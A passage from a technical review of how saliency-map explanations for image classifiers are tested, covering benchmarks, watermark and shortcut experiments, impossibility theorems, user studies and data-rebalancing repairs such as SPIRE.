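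Each map gets two scores. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total importance that falls on the relevant objects. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K most important pixels that fall on those objects, where K is the number of pixels the objects cover. For example, if the relevant object is a cube and 6 of the map's total importance of 10 falls on it, the mass accuracy is 0.6. If the cube covers 50 pixels and 40 of the 50 most important pixels lie on it, the rank accuracy is 0.8.

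An advantage of this design is that it uses only unaltered images of the kind the network was trained on. However, the mask shows what a person would need to look at to answer the question, and the network may also use other objects. For example, to find the small cube, it may have to rule out a large one.

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) check the network as well as the data. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels, with a black background and up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a 10-by-10-pixel box and a 4-by-4-pixel box. They label the images by a rule, train a network on them, and test it on new images with every combination of objects that the rule covers, including images that differ in only one object. Near-perfect accuracy on all the combinations is good evidence that the network follows the rule.

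Two of the seven rules are simple and depend on one object, for instance "1 if the large box is present". The other five depend on several objects, for instance "1 if both boxes are present". Some of these five are conditional. For example, if the large box is present, the small box determines the label, and otherwise the letter does. A map succeeds if more than half of its total importance falls on the objects that matter.

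With the simple rules, most of the ten methods succeeded on average. The exceptions were plain gradients, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image), deconvolution and guided backpropagation. Plain gradients had passed the weight-randomisation check, so a method can pass that check and still fail to mark the right object. All methods did worse when the image contained more irrelevant objects, even though the rule stayed the same.

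With the complex rules, only one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded for every combination of objects, and only on one rule. In the published examples, integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule, so a user could not have told from the maps which rule the network followed. AlexNet and VGG16 showed the same decline from simple to complex rules. When photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background, every method's worst results were far below the threshold, even for simple rules.

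Some of these failures occur because a correct map is hard to define. Under the conditional rule, an image with only the large box gets the label 0 because the small box is missing. No pixels correspond to a missing box, and the benchmark scores the map on whether it focuses on the large one. The low scores in such cases may reflect the limits of saliency maps in general as much as the flaws of any one method.

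Kim and colleagues also describe a test by Zhou and colleagues (2022), who alter images so that the effect of one artificial feature on the prediction is known. That test is closer to the watermark problem, but it covers only networks that rely on a single feature.

Tests with artificial features share a weakness because the feature the method should mark is also the most conspicuous thing in the image. If the feature is a white box on a black background, for example, a method that marked anything bright would also score well.

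### Watermarks that carry no information

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, separated these two possibilities. They made three versions of a dataset containing 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five random starts for each of five splits of the data.

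They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a network gives a random dog photograph a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph:

| Training images | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Without watermarks | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The networks trained on confounded images lost 13 percentage points when the watermark stopped predicting the label, while those trained on balanced images lost none. A useful saliency map should reflect such a large difference.

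Clark and colleagues computed maps with deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (an approximation to the Shapley method) and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation. For each map, they divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average importance in the whole image. For all three kinds of network, the ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, but whether the training images were confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. An edge detector, which doesn't use a network, gave a similar pattern.

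The ratio was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. Those networks' AUROC was about five points lower on confounded test images than on images without watermarks, so the unfamiliar watermark probably did affect their output, and highlighting it may have been correct. But the maps could not show that a network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs.

In a second experiment, the researchers reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. This preserved the information in the pictures, and the networks performed about as well as before. Gradient SHAP and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of network. This fits how gradient times input works,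 since it gives little importance to pixels with values near zero. Deconvolution and the other variant of layer-wise relevance propagation still gave the watermark extra importance, apparently because they respond more to its edges.

Another experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs, using 15,000 of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded version, half the animal photographs were darker than normal and half the vehicle photographs were brighter. Networks trained on this version had an AUROC of 96.8% on similar images and 64.3% on images whose brightness didn't predict the label. The share of importance that saliency methods assigned to brightness still depended mainly on how bright the test image was. Only deconvolution responded differently when brightness had predicted the label in training.

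These results weaken one of the best-known successes of saliency analysis, the source tag on horse photographs. Clark and colleagues tested layer-wise relevance propagation with the same settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used, and it marked watermarks whether or not they predicted the label. The map of the tag was therefore weak evidence of a learned shortcut. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also confirmed the shortcut by editing photographs, a test that doesn't depend on the map, so their conclusion about the classifier stands. The claim that the method can find such faults reliably needs re-examination. Clark and colleagues raise the same doubt about successes in Atari games and medical imaging, where the informative objects often contrast sharply with their surroundings.

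The study used only one type of convolutional network, with default settings, and didn't test Grad-CAM or mask optimisation. It also ignored the signs of the importance values, although Adebayo and colleagues found that the signs in integrated gradients maps responded to changes in the network. A signed map might show the watermark as evidence for "dog" in a confounded network and as neutral in a balanced one. Hinns and Martens kept the signs in their segment tables and found that a watermark's influence emerged as the share of marked training images grew.

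A saliency map can also be correct to give high importance to a feature that doesn't predict the label. Suppose a watermark covers part of a dog and brightens the fur. A network could estimate the watermark's brightness from the background and subtract it from the fur. Its output would then depend on the watermark, so a faithful map would mark the watermark, even though the network uses it only to correct the image. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Removing the network's dependence on it could reduce accuracy.

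### Insertion and deletion curves

Researchers who can't build a task with a known answer often test maps on the original network by editing the image. For a deletion curve, they remove patches from most to least important and record the class probability after each step. The probability should fall quickly if the map is good, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For an insertion curve, they start from an empty image and restore the most important patches first, so a larger area is better.

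The two tests can favour different maps. In the ship photograph with four patches, the classifier outputs "ship" if the hull (C) is visible or if the funnel (A) and the anchor (B) are both visible. The cloud (D) has no effect. The score is 1 for "ship" and 0 otherwise, and the area is the average score over the five patch counts from zero to four.

| Order of importance | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
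|---|---|---|
| A, C, D, B | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C, D, A, B | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The first order is better for destroying the evidence, and the second is better for finding a sufficient patch. The choice of fill also affects the result, as it does in ROAR and ROAD.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured these effects on breast MRI scans. They tested the maps on 116 scans from a dataset of 1,022, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The classifier was a vision transformer that processes a scan as a series of slices. They removed 5% of the patches at a time, in four ways. Three filled the patches with black, white or the lowest intensity in each scan, and the black and white values were far outside the scans' range. The fourth, attention masking, excludes patches from the transformer's calculations and so needs no fill.

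The areas under the deletion curves included the following:

| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

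Gradient attention rollout and Grad-SAM combine a transformer's attention weights with gradients. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over positions.

Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking depends on the replacement. Gradient attention rollout comes first with black patches and Grad-CAM with white ones, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap in every column, so the change in first place could be due to chance. The replacement had a much clearer effect on how the methods compared with a random order. No method did noticeably better than random with black patches, whereas all four did with attention masking. An area of 0.355 is close to one third, which is what a network would average if it gave the same answer for every damaged scan. Black patches probably ruined the prediction wherever they were, so that version of the test could not distinguish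 a good map from a bad one.

Other choices also affected the results. With attention masking, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, but gradient attention rollout was slightly better over the first 30% of deletions. Whether a method used a specific class made a larger difference. Some attention maps are the same for every class, so the researchers made the comparison fairer by averaging the other methods' maps over all three classes. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the area for a random order, so much of its advantage had come from using a specific class.

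The classifier was only 57% accurate, so the ranking may differ for a better network. The test is still valid, because a saliency map should describe a poor classifier as faithfully as a good one.

### What a complete map cannot guarantee

The experiments leave open whether a better-designed map would be reliable. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a large family of methods can't be guaranteed to show even whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same if one feature changed a little.

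The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, the common form of the Shapley method. A complete method divides the whole difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline among the features. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's importance depends only on its own function. The theorem also requires the class of possible models to include functions made of straight pieces, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent. Finally, the baseline must include values outside the small range in question, as a black image usually does.

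For a model with a single feature and a single baseline value $x'$, completeness leaves only one possible importance:

$$\Phi=f(x)-f(x')$$

Suppose the feature is the brightness of a pixel, with $x=0.5$ and $x'=0$, and the question is how the output behaves between 0.4 and 0.6. Here are three models that all output 0.5 at both $x$ and $x'$:

- One outputs 0.5 everywhere.
- One falls from 0.5 to 0.4 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.4, then rises with a slope of 1.
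- One rises from 0.5 to 0.6 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.4, then falls with a slope of $-1$.

The pixel's importance is zero in all three models, although near the image the output is flat in one, rises in another and falls in the third. Changing the output at the baseline to 0.1 gives the pixel an importance of 0.4 without changing any model's behaviour near the image. The main step of the proof is that one can produce any importance value by choosing a model's behaviour away from the image, whatever the model does near it. Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels, because one can add up functions of this kind.

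Any rule for reading the map must then treat the rising and falling models alike. If the rule gives the answer "rising" with probability $q$, its answer is correct for the rising model with probability $q$ and for the falling one with probability $1-q$. These probabilities add up to 1, as for a coin toss. So sensitivity (the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present) and specificity (the chance of not reporting one that is absent) can't add up to more than 1 across all the models.

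The theorem concerns the worst case, so the maps could still be informative in practice if trained networks rarely resemble these examples. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this possibility on networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. Integrated gradients, SHAP and three other methods, including plain gradients, were close to guessing when used to predict how changing one pixel would affect the output. On data with about ten features per example, the simpler methods sometimes did much better. The image test considered only single pixels, which usually have tiny effects, so it doesn't show how well maps perform for whole objects, though the theorem does extend to groups of features.

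The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they aren't complete. The gradient at $x$ is 0, 1 or $-1$ in the three example models, which is correct in each case. But it is only guaranteed to be right for a sufficiently small change, and you can't tell from the gradient how small that is.

Running the model on changed inputs escapes the theorem for a different reason: it measures the behaviour in question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that tries $n$ random values of a feature within a range $\delta$ and reports a dependence if the output moves by more than a threshold. It never reports a dependence that doesn't exist. If the largest change is at least $\varepsilon$ and the output can't change faster than a rate $L$, the chance of detecting a real dependence is

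$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, each run has a 10% chance of detecting it, so 44 runs will detect it 99% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten watermark pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would give over 90% sensitivity. Testing one specific edit, such as blurring the spoon in the chocolate sauce photograph, takes far less computation because no other edits need to be checked.

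*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result, that one importance score per feature can't accurately represent simple functions with a group of correlated features. Assigning importance to groups of features can represent these functions accurately. The funnel and anchor illustrate the problem because they are sufficient only together.

### Changing the map without visibly changing the image

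Someone can also alter a saliency map on purpose by making imperceptible changes to the image, as shown in work by Zhang and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues that Poolpol and colleagues cite.

A function with very small ripples shows how this is possible:

$$f(x)=x+0.001\sin(1000x)$$

At $x=0$ the gradient is 2. At $x=0.00314$ it is almost exactly 0, although the output has risen by only about 0.003. A gradient map would mark the feature as important in one image and irrelevant in the other. Each map would give the correct slope at its own point, but neither would describe the general trend, which has a slope of 1.

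Checking the map matters most when the person who supplies the image could benefit from a misleading map, for example one that hides a classifier's reliance on a watermark. Recomputing the map after adding faint noise to the image may reveal the problem. Removing the watermark and running the classifier again is more reliable because it doesn't use the map.

### Choosing a check

The right check depends on the hypothesis the map is meant to support. A method's success on one task is only weak evidence that it will work on another, so the check should ideally use the network being studied and similar images.

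| Hypothesis | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| The map reflects what the network learned in training. | Randomise all the weights and compare the maps with their signs. Compare them with an edge detector's output too. |
| The network learned to use a watermark as a sign of the class. | Train another network on data where the watermark is equally common in every class, and compare the maps. Then insert and remove the watermark. |
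| The marked pixels are necessary for the output. | Plot a deletion curve against a random order, using at least two replacements, and check that the score falls below the threshold. |
| The marked pixels are sufficient for the output. | Plot an insertion curve in the same way, and check that the score reaches the threshold. |
| The network needs two regions in combination. | Test the saliency method on a network known to follow a rule of this kind. Then hide each region separately and both together. |
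| A particular change to the image would alter the output. | Make the change and run the network. |
| The map would hold for a nearly identical image. | Add faint noise several times and compare the maps. |

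## What people conclude from saliency maps, and what a correct map leaves open

A saliency map can pass every faithfulness check and still be of little use to its reader. Researchers test how useful maps are by giving people a task, such as predicting a network's output or deciding whether a network is fit to use, and measuring whether maps improve their answers. The benefit depends heavily on the task. Most of these experiments used image classifiers that were standard between 2017 and 2022, so they don't show how well people read maps of current vision-language models. Even a reader who understands a correct map perfectly can't tell from it whether the marked feature is related to the label.

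### Predicting a network's output

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG16 network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each prediction, participants studied 12 similar photographs with the network's results, including three animals it had missed and three false detections. Half the participants also saw layer-wise relevance propagation maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were making a prediction about.

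Participants who saw saliency maps predicted 60.7% of the network's outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't ($p=0.045$). Over 14 photographs, that is less than one extra correct answer per person. The network's output included the animal for ten of the photographs, correctly for six and wrongly for four, so someone who always predicted that it would include the animal would have scored 71%. Participants didn't know this proportion. They expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in 42.9%.

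Across both groups, participants predicted 79.4% of the correct detections but only 46.9% of the false detections and 36.7% of the misses. The study's conclusion gives higher figures for the last two, 49.2% and 43.8%, which match the overall accuracy of the group with maps. If those figures describe that group, people without maps predicted about 45% of the false detections and 30% of the misses, and the maps mainly helped people predict misses. But Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't support conclusions about individual kinds of error, partly because it included no photographs in which the network correctly reported nothing.

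The maps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, parts that a map can mark, such as legs and ears, made up 83.9% of the features named by the group with maps and 54.6% of those named by the group without. The group without maps mentioned backgrounds and colours more often. The focus on such parts isn't necessarily an improvement, because a network may also respond to contrast or lighting, which a map can't assign to particular pixels.

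Other tasks produced much larger benefits. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, gathered data from 1,150 online participants. People first saw images with a classifier's predictions and maps, and then predicted its output on new images without maps. The usefulness of a method after $K$ training images is the ratio

$$\text{Utility}_K=\frac{\text{accuracy after training with maps}}{\text{accuracy after training without maps}}$$

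One comparison group instead saw maps of where people tend to look, to control for the possibility that any heat map would help. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last of three sessions.

| Maps seen in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Where people look | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
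| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by backgrounds such as snow and grass, and Grad-CAM maps made this rule much easier to learn. The second sorted leaves into types that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and all the methods helped a little. The third task used ImageNet photographs, half of which the model had misclassified. Over the three sessions, no method did better than showing no maps. With about 30 people in each condition, the small differences between methods may be due to chance, but the difference between tasks is too large to be due to chance.

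Colin and colleagues also found that standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which maps would help people. A map's complexity and the difficulty of telling what mattered in the marked region were better predictors. For example, a large patch of snow is easy to name, but a patch of fur could matter for its colour, its texture or the shape of the ear it covers.

### Judging which of two features matters

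In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom. In some training sets the caption always matched the label, and in others it was often or always random. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. For cabs, all the networks relied mainly on the picture.

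Fifty online workers then looked at integrated gradients and SmoothGrad maps. Each worker saw maps from one network, four images at a time, and rated the importance of the picture and the caption from one to ten. Their ratings correctly identified which was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With six tasks each, the workers made only 300 judgements, so the two-point gap could easily be chance. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For the cab network trained with matching captions, workers thought the caption mattered more.

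The experiment can't show whether the mistakes came from the maps or from how people read them. The maps may have marked the captions only because letters are conspicuous, so some workers may have read the maps correctly and still been misled.

How software draws a map also affects how people judge it. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked people whether Grad-CAM maps fitted an object in a photograph. They displayed the maps as heat maps, contour lines or plain masks, and varied the range of values shown. Both the display style and the distribution of values influenced the answers. People also accepted maps that extended beyond the object more readily than maps that covered too little of it.

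This tolerance could hide the fault in the ship example. If a network relies on both the ship and the surrounding water, its map should cover both, but a viewer may dismiss the highlighted water as imprecision. Fixing the colour scale and cut-off before viewing any maps would at least prevent the viewer from adjusting the display until the map fits the ship.

### Deciding whether a network is fit to use

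People often use saliency maps to decide whether to trust a network. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and maps from one of three gradient-based methods. They rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

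A classifier without faults received median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three saliency methods, and one that relied on backgrounds received 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that its maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the classifier. Participants rejected other faulty classifiers more firmly, such as one trained on wrong labels (1, 2 and 1), mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

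Depending on predictions is a serious problem when people are looking for spurious features, because a network that relies on one may still give correct answers, which leaves the map as the only clue. However, Adebayo and colleagues point out that people may depend less on predictions in tasks where they can't judge the answers themselves. Every participant saw maps, so the study doesn't show how people would have rated the classifiers without them.

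*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) addressed this second problem with a larger experiment on dog breeds. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine learning model before. One group received a warning about possible spurious signals and the other did not. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps, scores from a method called TCAV, or a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

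TCAV, which the study of captions had introduced, measures a network's sensitivity to a concept that the user names, such as "stripes". The user supplies images with and without the concept, and a linear classifier finds the direction $v$ that separates them in one of the network's layers. If $z(x)$ is that layer's response to image $x$, the score for class $c$ is the share of the class's images $X_c$ for which a small step in this direction raises the logit:

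$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_c:\ \nabla_z S_c(z(x))\cdot v>0\}\big|}{|X_c|}$$

The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were as follows.

| Shown with the predictions | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

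Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV enabled people to reject the faulty network, and only when they had been warned. Maps lowered the network's median rating from 4 to 3, which is neutral, whether or not people had been warned. The warning probably helped people using TCAV because TCAV gives a suspected feature a name and a number, whereas people looking at a map have to recognise the feature themselves.

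### Confirming a suspected fault and discovering an unsuspected one

Suppose a network detects arthritis in knee X-rays from a hospital's tag in the image. An engineer who suspects this can collect X-rays with the tag and compute maps for the class that it predicts, as Adebayo and colleagues advise. Without that suspicion, the engineer has to come across an X-ray with the tag, notice that the map marks it and realise that it shouldn't matter. If none of the sampled X-rays has a tag, the maps can't mark it.

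False alarms are also a bigger problem for discovery. In experiments without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that maps often marked a tag even when the network didn't rely on it. As an invented example, suppose a map marks the tag for 90% of networks that rely on it and 60% of those that don't. If an engineer has good reason to think there is a 50% chance of a fault, seeing the tag marked raises that to 60%:

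$$\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.6\times0.5}=0.6$$

If one network in ten has this fault and the engineer has no particular reason to suspect this network, the same map raises the probability from 10% to just 14%. The engineer would still have to remove the tag and run the network again in both cases, but someone searching without a suspicion would follow up many more false leads.

Some faults are hard to confirm even when an engineer suspects them. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to associate a blurred background with one class. Neither the saliency methods they tested nor TCAV reliably revealed this association. Even if a map correctly marked the background, a reader couldn't tell from it that the network was relying on the blur.

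Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that maps contain more information about unsuspected faults than people can see in them. They trained 100 sound and 100 faulty networks for each of several artificial cues, such as a small square or a stripe added to simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind to tell whether a map came from a faulty network, and tested it on maps from the rest. It was correct for 79.9% of maps when the cue was a square and 83.1% when it was a stripe. Its accuracy was higher, at 83.7% and 90.1%, for images from the affected class that did not contain the cue.

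This shows that the fault can leave traces in maps of ordinary images. But the second classifier was trained on 140 networks labeled as having the fault or not, whereas the engineer doesn't know about the tag. Such a classifier could help screen for faults that someone has already thought of and can reproduce. Cardozo and colleagues have not shown that it would detect a new kind of fault.

The husky and wolf experiment is better evidence that people can discover a fault from maps. Participants learned the rule by studying examples, and Grad-CAM raised their final accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. However, the conditions were unusually favourable because the relevant feature, the background, was present in every photograph and was large, visible and easy to name. A small tag that appears in a fifth of the images is a harder test.

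### What maps showed in chest X-ray networks

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained deep networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) uses the case to show what a correct map leaves open. The networks did well on X-rays held back from the original collection. Their saliency maps marked cloudy areas of the lungs, but also the edges of the image, the outline of the heart and the laterality markers, letters that label the left or right side of the body.

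The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the networks relied on the markers. Because the positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, features of the source predicted the diagnosis. According to Oh and Jin, the networks lost about half their performance on X-rays from new hospitals, where this relationship no longer held.

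The saliency maps correctly showed that the model relied on the markers, but they highlighted them in the same way as the cloudy areas of the lungs. To recognise the markers as spurious, a reader had to know what radiologists look for and where the X-rays came from. Almost anyone can see that a printed letter isn't a symptom, but the outline of the heart is harder to judge because it is part of the body and could plausibly be relevant to some diagnoses.

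### Features that never come apart

Testing at new hospitals exposed the problem because the relationship between source and diagnosis did not hold there. Oh and Jin then consider a spurious feature that predicts the diagnosis in every population available for testing. Their example is how patients are positioned for an X-ray, apart from differences due to the beam's direction. If sick patients everywhere lie or sit differently from healthy ones, a network can rely on posture instead of signs of disease and still pass every external test.

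Let $g(x)$ be 1 if an X-ray shows signs of disease, and let $s(x)$ be 1 if the patient has the posture typical of sick patients. Suppose one network outputs $g(x)$, another outputs $s(x)$, and the two features agree for every patient in the available data $D$:

$$g(x)=s(x)\quad\text{for all }x\in D$$

The networks then make identical predictions on $D$, so they have the same accuracy, errors and any other measure calculated from those predictions. Adding data from another hospital doesn't distinguish the networks if the features agree there too. If the features disagree there, the second network's fault becomes visible, but then the feature it uses doesn't predict the diagnosis everywhere.

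A single sick patient with a healthy patient's posture would distinguish the networks, but by assumption no such patient occurs naturally. Oh and Jin describe two ways around this. Researchers could edit an X-ray to add signs of disease without changing the posture, or find a ward that positions all its patients identically. Either approach requires knowing what the disease looks like or where posture and disease should be unrelated, and neither the network nor its map provides that information.

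The argument applies to tests that compare predictions with diagnoses. A faithful map could still distinguish the two networks if it marked the lungs for one and the shoulders for the other, but it would not show which region contains the disease. The map might also fail to distinguish the networks, because posture affects the whole image.

Perfect agreement between the features is also rarer than near agreement. Suppose they disagree in one patient in 1,000. A test set of 10,000 would then include about ten such patients, but the networks' accuracy would differ by only 0.1 percentage points. Researchers would probably overlook this gap unless they already suspected posture and looked for those ten patients.

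Oh and Jin extend the argument to networks with no spurious features. Two networks could give the right answer for every possible input but reach it by different internal steps, and at most one of them could work the way the disease does. Faithful explanations would describe both networks correctly, so faithfulness alone can't establish how the disease works. A designer could build known causes into a network, but then the knowledge comes from the designer. Oh and Jin therefore accept explanations of accurate models as a source of hypotheses about the world, provided that theory or experiments independently support them.

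### Location without meaning

Even when the marked region is clearly relevant, a map doesn't show what the network inferred from it. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PaliGemma-3B, a small vision-language model. When asked whether a dog on a surfboard was wearing a collar, the model concentrated its attention on the dog but answered "No", although the dog's red collar was clearly visible. In another case, a model answered "No" when asked whether there was a chair, although its attention was entirely on the chair.

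Attention maps show how strongly a network weights each part of the image when it combines information. Unlike the saliency maps defined earlier, they don't directly measure the effect on an output. But covering the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma, so these regions contained information the models needed.

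Mann and colleagues tested whether concentrated attention predicts a correct answer, using 3,090 questions and three models. They counted the separate clusters in each map and measured its entropy, which is low when attention is concentrated in a few places. Neither measure had a detectable relationship with correctness (the correlations were 0.001 for the number of clusters and $-0.012$ for entropy). Asking a model the same question ten times and checking how often its answers agreed predicted correctness much better, with a correlation of 0.429.

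These measures describe how concentrated the attention is, but not whether it falls on the right object. A tight cluster on the surfboard would score as well as one on the dog. The near-zero correlations therefore show that concentrated attention is no guide to correctness, but they don't show that attention to the right object is useless. A larger classifier trained on full attention maps from LLaVA-1.5 distinguished correct from incorrect answers to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.725. The models, which also included Qwen2-VL-7B, are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

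In a photograph of three baseball players, the model's attention formed three separate clusters, but it answered "Four" with a probability of 92%. Someone who saw only the map might reasonably have concluded that the model had counted correctly.

As with the fishing rod, painting out the collar and asking again would be more informative. If that lowers the probability of "Yes", the model had responded to the collar, but not strongly enough to answer correctly. The attention map could look the same even if the model wasn't using the collar at all.

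## Using the findings to improve the model

Once an intervention confirms a fault, the right repair depends on the kind of fault. A classifier that recognises ships by the water around them needs training photographs in which ships and water appear separately. Separating objects from their usual surroundings would not help a classifier that recognises the ball in a photograph but gives "dog" a higher score.

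| Finding | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| The output depends on a spurious feature. | Break the correlation in the training data, retrain the last layer, or penalise dependence on the feature. |
| The network doesn't respond to a relevant object or feature. | Add examples in varied settings and retrain the earlier layers too. |
| The network recognises a secondary object but scores another class higher. | Train with a label for every object and give each class its own threshold. |
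| The label is wrong or leaves out an object. | Correct the label before changing the model. |
| A few scattered pixels are enough for a confident output. | Use input dropout or an ensemble, though both help only partly. |

### Breaking a correlation in the training data

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) studied a ResNet18 trained to detect objects in COCO photographs. The network detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in photographs without them. Hiding the people in photographs that contained both changed the network's answer for "tennis racket" 63% of the time. Rackets without players may be harder to see, and hiding a person damages much of the image, but together the two results are good evidence that the network relied on people to detect rackets.

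A saliency map could have hidden this fault. In one photograph, the network missed the racket once the person was removed and reported a racket when only the person remained, yet the gradient map suggested that the network wasn't using the person.

Their repair method, SPIRE, sorts the training images into four groups according to which of two objects they contain. It then adds edited copies of images so that the presence of one object no longer predicts the presence of the other. The table shows their worked example of 200 images, where the objects are ships and water. The last column shows an earlier method, which removes one of the objects at random from each image.

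| Group | Original | After SPIRE | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship and water | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Ship only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Water only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

SPIRE removes the water from 40 images that contain both a ship and water, and removes the ship from another 40. It also adds a ship to 40 images that contain neither, and adds water to another 40. Half of the images with water then contain a ship, as do half of those without. After random removal, 62% of the images with water contain a ship, compared with 33% of those without, so water still predicts the label.

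The edits can create a new spurious feature. If researchers only covered the water around ships with grey boxes, every image with a grey box would contain a ship, and the network could learn to use the box to predict a ship. In the example, half of SPIRE's images with a removed object contain a ship, as do half of those with an inserted object.

When a class is rare, fully balancing the groups could require far more edited images than real ones. SPIRE then only makes the class equally common with and without the spurious object. Let $B$, $M$, $S$ and $N$ be the numbers of images with both objects, only the main object, only the spurious object and neither. If the two objects tend to occur together, SPIRE adds $\delta$ images to each of the two middle groups, where

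$$\frac{B}{B+S+\delta}=\frac{M+\delta}{M+N+\delta}$$

Suppose the groups contain 90, 10, 410 and 490 images. The solution is $\delta=80$, and ships then make up 90 of the 580 images with water and 90 of the 580 without.

Plumb and colleagues tested SPIRE on pairs of COCO objects, controlling how strongly the two objects were correlated in the training data. SPIRE gave the highest accuracy on balanced data when the correlation was strong. When it was weak, neither SPIRE nor the five competing methods made much difference. In five of the 13 original pairs, the network lost little or no accuracy on balanced data even when the correlation in its training data was almost perfect. Because a network may not rely on a correlation in its data, researchers should check that it does before attempting a repair.

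The largest improvement was in distinguishing runways from streets, where the network had relied on aeroplanes. Average precision rose from 48.9% to 83.2% on balanced data and fell from 95.0% to 92.8% on the original data. The test used only unedited photographs, so the network couldn't have gained by recognising grey boxes. The evidence is weaker for a skin-cancer dataset in which coloured stickers predicted the label. Average precision on balanced data rose from 71.0% to 76.4%, but the test had to include edited images because too few malignant images had stickers.

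### Retraining only the last layer

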